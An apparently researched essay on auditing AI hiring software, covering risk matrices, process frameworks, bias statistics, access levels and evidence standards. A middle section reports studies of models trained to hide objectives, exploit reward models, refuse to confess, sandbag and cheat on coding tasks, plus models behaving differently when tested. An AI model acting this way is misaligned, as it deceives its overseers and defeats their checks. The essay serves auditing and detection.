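The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that 9 is worse than 8 but nobody has defined how much worse. Multiplication is not defined on such a scale, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains, so the table doesn't show that the career-break failure is five times as urgent as the form failure. Even the order of the two failures depends on which numbers label the levels. If the team renumbers the top of the severity scale so that 8 becomes 10, 9 becomes 60 and 10 becomes 100, worse failures still get higher numbers, so the new scale is as legitimate as the old one. But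 the career-break failure now scores 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 and the form failure scores 60 × 2 × 3 = 360, which puts the form failure first.

The wrong-name emails show the problem more clearly, because they outrank the exclusion of disabled applicants by 60 to 54 on the original scale. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy risk analysis, contains the same warning about failures with high severity and low occurrence. The severity scale is also awkward because it ranks different kinds of harm together. A hiring version would need to place a privacy breach somewhere between an insult and a lost job.

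Car makers have largely stopped multiplying the three ratings together. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies replaced the product with tables that turn the ratings into an action priority, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. Wheeler would sort failures by severity, then likelihood, then detection, which puts the form failure first. This method also gives odd results, since it ranks a failure rated 9, 1 and 1 ahead of one rated 8, 10 and 10.

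Wheeler never uses FMEA, because he considers the likelihood ratings very subjective. But he thinks that before production, when no data exist, it can help a team notice what it has overlooked. That is probably its main value to an auditor too. If the vendor's list omits career breaks, that omission matters more than any of the scores. Once the software is running, the vendor can replace many of its guesses about likelihood with counts.

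In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a related method to recruitment. They rated impact and likelihood in words with written definitions, such as "critical" or "rare", and examined the whole hiring process, including the interviewers. At a machinery company and a public university, they found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of the process. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies, such as independent review, were appropriate, though they expected some to be hard to introduce. This is useful evidence that the method finds problems people recognise, but the study did not measure whether hiring became fairer.

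### capAI: forty items from design to retirement

A SMACTR audit takes place before launch, whereas capAI continues until the company retires the system. In *capAI*, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) divide a system's life into design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and set out 40 review items across these stages. They devote half of the items to design and development, where they think people make the most critical decisions.

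Each item has a named respondent, such as the project manager, the data scientist or the senior manager responsible for AI. For the hiring software, the project manager would have to confirm that somebody checked whether the training data was representative, and the data scientist would describe how the model performs on legally protected characteristics. Later, the product owner would explain how the company monitors changes in the data and handles complaints. The last two items cover the risks of retiring the system, including what happens to applicants' records.

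The company produces three documents. The internal review protocol contains the answers to all 40 items and stays confidential, although the company might have to disclose it in a legal dispute. A summary datasheet goes to a public EU database. An optional external scorecard gives customers and other outsiders an overall risk score and information about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

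Floridi and colleagues published capAI in March 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The draft treated recruitment software as high-risk and required a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale or into use. It didn't specify how to carry one out. Most providers would be able to assess themselves, and capAI gave them a procedure and the paperwork that the draft required. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) describes capAI as a notable exception in a literature that contains little on the individual procedures. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, so a vendor that completes the 2022 version shows only that it meets the draft's requirements.

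Many of the items are also easy to satisfy on paper. One requires that the company "has defined" a strategy for monitoring, and a short outline is enough to meet it. To assess operating effectiveness, an auditor would have to check what alerts the monitoring produced and what staff did about them. A model can also pass the performance items by meeting criteria that the company chose for itself.

### Trying out an assurance prototype

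Few frameworks like these come with evidence that they work. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. They set five requirements for their own January 2026 framework, which is for third-party auditors. It had to examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage of a system's life and everyone with a stake in it, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and come with evidence from practice.

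The auditor begins by identifying the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities. The auditor uses a responsibility matrix to see whom to question about each stage, and takes the questions from an interview protocol. The auditor also collects data, code and documentation, and checks which outside rules apply, such as US guidance on model risk for banks. The auditor then uses a "maturity matrix" to grade process and outcome separately on every topic, with four grades from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". For example, when the topic is whether a system suits the organisation, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff already did the job, and the outcome grade depends on how well the finished system fits their work. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the auditor had too little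 access to judge.

Two of the researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already shut down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing system, and heard about problems that no test of the model would have revealed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what both teams knew about earlier decisions.

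Six practitioners then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and gave their opinions. Most considered it sound and easy to learn. One thought it too high-level, another found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

The trials are decent evidence that structured interviews can uncover organisational problems. They provide much less evidence about the outcome half of the framework, because the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation. The researchers also didn't follow the teams to see whether the recommendations improved anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that properly testing effectiveness would need a long-term randomised study. In the meantime, they suggest that a company with little money for assurance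 should spend it early, when a project like the tagging tool is still cheap to abandon.

### When the system changes after approval

An auditor who approves the scoring software in March may know little about it by September if the vendor has changed it. This is a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use other software. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes how an agent's behaviour can shift after release because its memory fills with outdated assumptions, the documents it retrieves get worse, or a tool it relies on starts to work differently. These changes don't affect the results of tests run before release, so those results still look valid. The paper proposes stating in advance which changes invalidate an earlier conclusion and how much of the testing the team must then repeat. The list of possible failures also needs updating. *Reliability Engineering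 for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to agents and covers failures such as tools that time out and agents that miscommunicate with each other.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) made 248,400 calls to language models over 13 months, asking them how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, only one of the original four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less, and its preference for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Every model in every round favoured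 elite universities, so a user relying on the original audit would still have been right to expect that bias, but wrong about its size.

The vendor of the hiring software may well rent its underlying model from a provider like OpenAI. Facchini found that such providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and recommends recording the model version with every response and running a new audit whenever the model changes. A process-led auditor can check whether both are done.

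Constantly repeating every test would be wasteful. *R-BED* (2026) divides continuous assurance into calendar-based reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by particular events. The retailer might review the software every year, monitor selection rates every week, and occasionally plant a faulty application to see whether recruiters catch it. It would reassess the software when the vendor supplied a new model. For smaller updates, *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) offers a way to narrow the work. The developer declares in advance which inputs an update should affect, then measures how often decisions change for any others. This approach may suit the EU's exemption for changes that a provider specified in its original assessment. If the vendor improves how the software reads pharmacy qualifications, the vendor could show that scores for drivers and cashiers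 barely changed, but it would still have to test whether the new scores for pharmacists are fair.

SMACTR and capAI do not provide for much of this. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared thirteen frameworks, including these two, in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* and concluded that existing approaches rely on documents and lack the automation that agents require. They rated their own framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed, so the comparison deserves some caution. The criticism is also a little unfair to capAI, which requires a monitoring strategy and periodic reviews, though the company decides how often to hold the reviews.

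Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, automated part of the work for RepoAudit, an agent that searches code for bugs and can block a change based on what it finds. Their software links each piece of evidence about RepoAudit to the configuration that produced it. When they switched the underlying model from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the software stopped counting the older evidence and recalculated its verdict, which is "inconclusive" whenever required evidence is missing. After a change of policy, recalculation took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one setting and 1.62 seconds for a thousand. The software can therefore withdraw an outdated approval quickly, but a new approval also requires running RepoAudit again, which these times exclude. The experiment did not measure how well RepoAudit finds bugs.

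### From sound process to sound system

Process-led audits rely on inferring how a system behaves from how people built it. Floridi and colleagues base capAI on the premise that companies can avoid the most common failures by adopting a standardised, auditable process. Kim and colleagues also assume that process shapes behaviour, but say that their framework does not establish a causal link. The assumption is reasonable because many faults come from skipped steps. A team that has to compare scores for men and women will find gaps that another team never looks for. If the first team then fixes those gaps, its system should have fewer faults.

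A vendor could complete all 40 capAI items honestly and still produce hiring software that puts ill people at a disadvantage. It might define a good hire as someone who stayed for two years, document that choice, and test the scores by sex, age and ethnicity. If people with long-term illnesses in the old hiring records tended to leave early because the shifts were rigid, the software would mark down applicants whose CVs resemble theirs. Without health data, the vendor could not run the comparison that would reveal this. Real industries with strong processes have failures too. Raji and colleagues hold up aerospace as a model of disciplined engineering, but also cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a reminder that safety work is never finished.

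Conversely, a poorly documented system can work well. For example, a small vendor's only engineer might write a simple scoring rule in a week, with points for a required licence and for relevant experience, and keep no requirements document, datasheet or test results. Researchers might later find that the scores predict job performance well and show no gap between groups, but a process-led auditor would have found almost every step missing.

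Both cases are compatible with the view that a sound process makes a sound system *more likely*. Suppose that 70 out of 100 hiring products are sound, and that 80% of the sound products have complete records but only 40% of the faulty ones do. Then 56 sound and 12 faulty products have complete records, so a product with complete records has an 82% chance of being sound, compared with 70% for the whole group. Of the 32 products without complete records, 14 are sound. These percentages are invented, and Kim and colleagues' caution suggests that nobody yet has good figures to replace them. If makers of faulty products learn to produce complete records as often as everyone else, the 82% chance falls back to 70%, and the records no longer help the auditor judge whether a product is sound.

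A better defence of process-led audits is that records show whether a team can repeat a good result and who can correct a bad one. The lone engineer's rule works, but if the engineer leaves and the retailer wants a version for warehouse jobs, nobody will know why a licence earned ten points or which applicants the engineer had in mind. When an applicant with a long-term illness complains, the careful vendor can use its files to find the two-year definition of a good hire, the manager who approved it and the data behind it. It can then change the definition, retrain the software and work out which past applicants would have scored higher.

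This reply assumes that the manager is willing to pay for the correction and that the system's components still exist. If the vendor built its software on a model that the provider has since retired, good records will not be enough to rebuild it. The vendor also had no reason to open its files until somebody complained, and a rejected applicant rarely knows what counted against them in the software's assessment.

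## Technical audits: testing the system itself

A technical auditor can calculate how different groups fare without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. The auditor can run applications through the scoring software or use decisions it has already produced. Approval forms and datasheets make this work faster, but the auditor can do much of it without them.

### From a claim to a measurement

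The vendor claims that its scores do not disadvantage women. "Disadvantage" could mean that women get lower average scores, that fewer of them reach the cut-off, or that the software overlooks capable women more often than capable men. The auditor has to choose which quantity to measure and what limit to set. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) expresses this choice as a function, *g*. For a system *f*, *g(f)* is the amount by which the chosen quantity exceeds the limit, and the system complies when *g(f)* is zero or less.

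A common measure in hiring is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the retailer's policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80, then *g(f)* is 0.80 minus the ratio. The notation is useful because anyone who fills it in must commit to a number.

The auditor then needs data. Past decisions show what happened to real applicants, but many of them may have left the question about sex blank. Invented applications avoid that problem because the auditor chooses the names. The auditor can submit the same CV once under a man's name and once under a woman's, much as the résumé study of 2004 did with employers, and any difference in score must come from the name. That test can't show how real men and women fare, because their CVs differ in more than the name. Cen and Alur warn that different ways of building test data could produce very different results.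 New York City's bias-audit law requires past decisions where there are enough of them.

Auditors also need to break results down by group, because an overall figure can hide a complete failure for one group, as *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) explains. If 20 of 1,000 applicants used the accessible form and the software misjudged all 20 but nobody else, its overall accuracy would still be 98%.

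The auditor should set the limit and the rule for interpreting the result before seeing any figures. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to choose a limit that the software meets. During the test, the auditor records the software version and the cut-off, and lists the applications that produced no score. If the software cannot read CVs from a website that mostly women use, dropping those CVs would hide the fault. The auditor then reports the result with its uncertainty, and names the groups and jobs with too little data.

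### What a ratio of 0.75 can establish

Suppose 400 men and 400 women applied, and the software selected 120 of the men and 90 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75, which is below the policy's minimum of 0.80.

The ratio for these 800 people was 0.75, and as a description of them it has no sampling uncertainty. But the vendor's claim is about how the software treats applicants in general, including next month's. For that claim the 800 are a sample, and another 800 would give a somewhat different ratio even if the software stayed the same.

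The usual calculation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because ratios are lopsided (they can't go below zero but have no upper limit). The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/90 − 1/400 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.120.

The natural logarithm of 0.75 is about −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.523 to −0.052, and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.95. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new samples of applicants, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true ratio.

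This interval excludes 1, so there is fairly good evidence that the software selects women less often than men. Whether the true ratio is below 0.80 is still unclear, because the data are compatible with both 0.65, a clear breach, and 0.90, a comfortable pass.

Whether the software passes therefore depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the presumption stands unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The data on these 800 applicants can't overturn either a presumption of compliance or a presumption of breach. Presuming compliance also gives the company a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves a breach, whereas under a presumption of breach the company has to produce enough data to clear itself.

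With ten times the data and the same rates, the software selects 1,200 of 4,000 men and 900 of 4,000 women. The standard error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, and the interval narrows to about 0.70 to 0.81, which still barely includes 0.80. The upper end would drop below 0.80 at about 5,330 applicants of each sex.

But suppose the auditor had decided in advance to test only whether the ratio is below 0.80, and to accept a 5% risk of wrongly reporting a breach if the true ratio is exactly 0.80. With that one-sided test, the upper confidence limit for the 8,000 applicants is 0.798, so the auditor would report a breach. Both rules are defensible but lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, so an auditor has to choose between them beforehand.

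More data reduces only sampling error. If the retailer has lost the rejected applications from one region, a larger sample may just give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

### Counting the people the software misses

Unlike the impact ratio, error-rate measures account for whether applicants could do the job. One example is the false negative rate, which here is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects.

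Suppose 150 of the 400 men and 120 of the 400 women were qualified. The software selected 105 of the qualified men and 84 of the qualified women, along with 15 unqualified men and 6 unqualified women. It missed 30% of the qualified applicants in each group, so on this measure it treats men and women alike, even though the impact ratio is still 0.75. If 150 women had been qualified and the software had still selected only 84 of them, it would have missed 44% of the qualified women, compared with 30% of the qualified men.

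The false negative rate can distinguish two situations that look identical in the impact ratio, but it is much harder to calculate. The auditor has to know who was qualified, but the retailer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Experts could read a sample of applications without seeing the scores, though this costs money. It would be cheaper to use the vendor's own definition of a good hire, which is someone who stayed for two years. But if that definition is unfair to people with long-term illnesses, software that reproduced it perfectly would also be unfair to them, even though its error rate would be zero for every group.

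### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known technical audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), compared the error rates of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing sets of test photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set and sorted the faces by both skin type and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Sorting the faces only by gender, or only by skin type, would have hidden part of this gap.

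A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported how the named companies had responded. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. The follow-up also tested products from two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

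*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, is among the later papers that cite the follow-up as evidence that public audits can prompt companies to improve. The timing and size of the changes make that likely. It also helps that the auditors had not given the companies the photographs, though the published paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker support than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in the first round, and they may also have improved from a worse start.

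The follow-up also shows how much an error rate depends on which predictions are counted. IBM's rerun of the audit found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas the independent retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the predictions that its product made with more than 99% confidence. Customers might see an error rate close to IBM's if they discard all less confident predictions, but not if they use them all.

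### What each kind of access allows

*Gender Shades* needed only what any developer using the products could get, which was the answer for each photograph. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and distinguish it from three other kinds. Applied to the scoring software, their scheme looks like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor of the scoring software could do |
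|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit applications and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See which rejections were close calls for the model |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Check whether the model works out an applicant's sex from a CV with no name on it |
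| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, details of deployment and internal test results | Trace a gap in scores to the two-year definition of a good hire |

Black-box testing works well for measuring how a system performs on average, but much less well for finding rare failures, because there are too many possible inputs to try. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the system fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

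White-box access can also strengthen evidence that a model does not behave in a particular way. Casper and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to flatter a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't do this, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. The same test would work for the sex of job applicants. In both cases, a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed.

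Training data and documentation help the auditor decide where to look and explain why a fault arose. Data access is also the only good way to check for some problems, such as illegal material in the training set. But the auditor can't use data and documentation alone to establish how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur point out that developers can train many models on the same data, and that these may differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every meaningful audit needs at least black-box access to the trained model.

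Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not always enough. The two papers differ mainly over how often an auditor needs more. Black-box access and a representative set of applications are enough to calculate the impact ratio. But if the claim is that no CV can trick the software into giving a top score, an auditor who can only submit CVs would learn little from failing to find one that does.

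Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues do not count training data as part of white-box access, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) does, and uses "grey-box" for access to a customer's logs and prompts without the model's weights. A report that claims white-box access should therefore list what the auditor received. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as three separate things. An auditor with full access but only three days for testing may not have time to rerun a test that looked wrong. Charnock and colleagues also argue that better access can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

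Companies usually object that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either send white-box tests to run on the company's own servers, so that the weights never leave, or work in a secure room on site. Building interfaces that are flexible enough for auditors and safe enough for companies is still a research problem.

### Searching for a fault nobody has described

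An auditor who calculates an impact ratio already knows what to look for. It is harder to find out whether a model has learned an unwanted behaviour that nobody has described. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret behaviour and other teams try to discover it.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and co-authors trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with differing access searched for this hidden objective and three found it. This shows that auditors can find a deliberately concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed or how much access contributes. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it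 knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues got round this by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers tested 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per model for each. Some of the average success rates were:

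| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts it to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, in which one AI model invents test scenarios for another | 30.9% |
| Altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

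The three best tools are all black-box, though tools that read or alter the model's internals sometimes helped. One that breaks internal activity into recognisable features raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. But having a helper write the first words of the answers exposed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

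Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue but had no helper, it never did so. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on them. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

These results suggest that, so far, methods for reading a model's internals add less to an audit than one might expect from the access they require. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool. The best black-box tools also need more control than an ordinary chat window gives, such as the ability to write part of the model's answer.

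In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer tool, an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one base model, trained the add-on to report them, and attached it to unfamiliar models built on the same base. On the AuditBench models, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. AuditBench itself reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the real lead may be closer to one percentage point than six.

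Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model from the 2025 experiment. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours, compared with two without it. It never reported the objective behind them, which was to score well with the reward model, so an auditor could have fixed all 16 behaviours without removing their cause.

Real audits are harder than these games because the auditor does not know in advance whether the model has a hidden behaviour. Every AuditBench model has one, and the agent is given that information, so the success rates do not show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues used the add-on to look for models that deliberately underperform when tested. It reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also wrongly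 reported it in 15.8% of responses from models with different faults.

A clean result from such a search should also change an auditor's opinion only moderately. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a search detects 58% of these faults with no false alarms. After a clean search, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the search detects only 22%, the average across tools for the hardest models, the chance falls to about 8%.

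### Is direct measurement the strongest evidence?

The case for technical audits is that they observe how a system behaves, while approvals and development records are only indirect evidence of it. Cen and Alur argue that training data, training methods and model design each leave open many possible behaviours, and only the finished model narrows them to one. They add that people can disguise their true preferences when an auditor watches them choose between applicants, whereas an AI system's answers to an auditor's queries are "guaranteed to be faithful" to what it would do in real use.

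"Guaranteed" is too strong, and Cen and Alur themselves leave to future work the problem of ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. How much this matters depends on the result. If an auditor finds that the live software scores a CV at zero for no good reason, and can reproduce the result, the fault is real whatever else is wrong with the audit. A clean result needs much more support. The test has to resemble real use, the tested version has to be the deployed one, the measure has to capture the harm, and neither the system nor its owner can behave differently because of the test.

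A test's result can depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real use. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how often AI models cheat on impossible coding tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. The study varied only the background material given to the model that invents the scenarios. When that model was given a real codebase as inspiration, the average score for one pair of models fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it was given transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour, another pair's average rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short summary of a related test was enough to produce most of that rise. Because the tested models stayed the same, these scores can't be read as rates of cheating in ordinary use. The retailer's auditor has an easier job because the retailer has thousands of real applications to draw on, though even those may not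 resemble next year's if the company starts hiring for different jobs.

The tested version may differ from the deployed one because the vendor has updated it or because the auditor tested only part of the system. Testing the vendor's model alone, for example, would miss every applicant the retailer's old keyword filter rejects. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. An auditor can check for differences between the versions by rerunning a few hundred applications from the live log and comparing the scores.

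More testing doesn't make up for using the wrong measure. The software could select men and women at equal rates but steer the women towards lower-paid jobs, and an auditor who calculated only the impact ratio would find nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. Much of US law also considers intent, as Cen and Alur note, but an auditor can't learn from the trained model what its developers intended.

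The hardest difference to rule out is that the system behaves differently under test than in live use. A company that knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A capable model may also detect an evaluation and respond differently, which Slater and colleagues describe as a growing concern. Auditors can make both less likely by keeping the test cases secret, arriving unannounced and mixing test applications in with real ones. They can also compare the test results with the live log for similar applicants. If women get through at nearly the same rate as men in the test but at three-quarters of the men's rate in the log, the auditor should report the log's figure and ask the vendor to explain the difference.

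## How much evidence an audit conclusion needs

Suppose the vendor says women did worse in the live log than in the test because an update in March made the software mark down part-time work, which affected more women than men. The vendor adds that an engineer fixed the fault on 2 May, before the auditor ran the test. If this is true, the log from January to June contains two bad months, and the software may be fine now. The auditor has to decide how much evidence to ask for before accepting this explanation.

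### From a signed letter to a repeated test

The auditor could collect six kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor gets | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Management statement | A signed letter from the vendor's director repeating the explanation | The director may be mistaken, and the vendor gains if the auditor believes it |
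| Interview | The engineer's account of the fault and the fix | The engineer may misremember or leave out something awkward |
| Document | A change ticket dated 2 May | Somebody may have written it later, or the fix may not have worked |
| Observation | A morning spent watching engineers release another update | People take more care in front of an auditor |
| Independent record | The hosting company's log of which version ran on which days | The log gives the date of a change but not its content |
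| Repeating the work | April's applications, scored again on the old and new versions | The auditor may have the wrong version or make a new mistake |

Accountants generally consider evidence more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if somebody wrote it down at the time. They still ask management for a statement, partly because it establishes who is answerable if it is false. But they don't accept it in place of other evidence they could reasonably expect to get.

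The appropriateness of evidence depends on its relevance as well as its reliability, so the order in the table can change with the question. Rescoring April's applications is the best way to find out whether the fault existed and has gone, but it can't show whether the director knew about it in March. An old email would be much better evidence of that.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that a test's conclusion can result from details of how auditors implement it, which readers can't see in the reported numbers. They applied a six-point check to their own audit of two open models on five safety benchmarks, and none of the results qualified as confirmatory. This is one small case study, but an auditor who reruns the vendor's test code will probably reproduce any mistakes in it. Writing new code from the vendor's description of the method is safer.

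The auditor should also consider what the vendor refuses to provide. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification. If the vendor won't supply the old version for testing and gives no good reason, the auditor shouldn't simply rely on the change ticket instead.

### Enough evidence, and errors large enough to matter

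An auditor needs more evidence when a claim is more likely to be wrong, and less when each piece of evidence is more reliable. But adding evidence doesn't correct a flaw that every piece shares. For example, if five colleagues heard about a fix from the same engineer, their accounts add very little to the engineer's own.

Auditors face the same problem when they use an AI model to grade another model's answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on three benchmarks, a single AI judge never reached the conventional standard of reliability, however many test items it graded. On a fourth, one judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30. The exact ceiling on reliability depends on which judges an auditor might choose from, but grading more items can't raise it.

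The claim also affects which evidence is worth adding. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its number of queries, and how much of the audited model it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating a gap between two groups. Access mattered most for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to the scoring software. But the general result makes sense, because collecting more scores won't help much if the vendor is faking them.

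Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. If the vendor publishes an impact ratio of 0.95 and the correct figure is 0.93, probably nobody would decide differently. If it publishes 0.81 and the correct figure is 0.79, the error is the same size but hides a breach of the retailer's 0.80 limit, so it is material. An error can also be material because of who it affects, as when the software misjudges only the 2% of applicants who use the accessible form.

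Financial auditors have established conventions for setting materiality thresholds, but AI auditors have fewer. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much a model must change before it needs certifying again. For the scoring software, the auditor could ask the retailer what share of wrongful rejections it would tolerate and use the answer to work out a sample size.

### Why 59 clean cases

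Suppose the auditor wants to show that failures are rarer than some rate *p*. If the true rate is exactly *p*, a randomly chosen case is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

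*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. Suppose the retailer rejects 20,000 applicants a year:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Failures at that rate among 20,000 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |

To rule out a small failure rate *p* with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ *p* cases with no failures, so ruling out a rate one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many cases. For a rate of 5%, the auditor needs 59 clean cases. Here, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were 5% or more, the auditor would get 59 clean cases at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 5%.

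The retailer requires a recruiter to review low-scoring applications before anyone rejects them. To test whether this happens, the auditor could draw 59 of the year's 20,000 rejections at random and check each for an earlier review. If all 59 have one, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the year's rejections were made without one. The test does not measure how careful the reviews were.

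If one of the 59 cases has no review, the auditor can no longer claim that result. A sample that allows for one failure needs 93 cases, and the auditor has to choose that size at the start. An auditor who starts with 59, finds a failure and adds another 34 gets two chances to pass the retailer. If the true rate is 5%, this raises the risk of wrongly passing it from 5% to about 7.5%. A small sample can also be unfair to the retailer. If recruiters miss only 1% of reviews, well within the limit, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including at least one failure.

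The formula also assumes a large population. To rule out five or more failures among only 100 rejections, 45 clean cases are enough.

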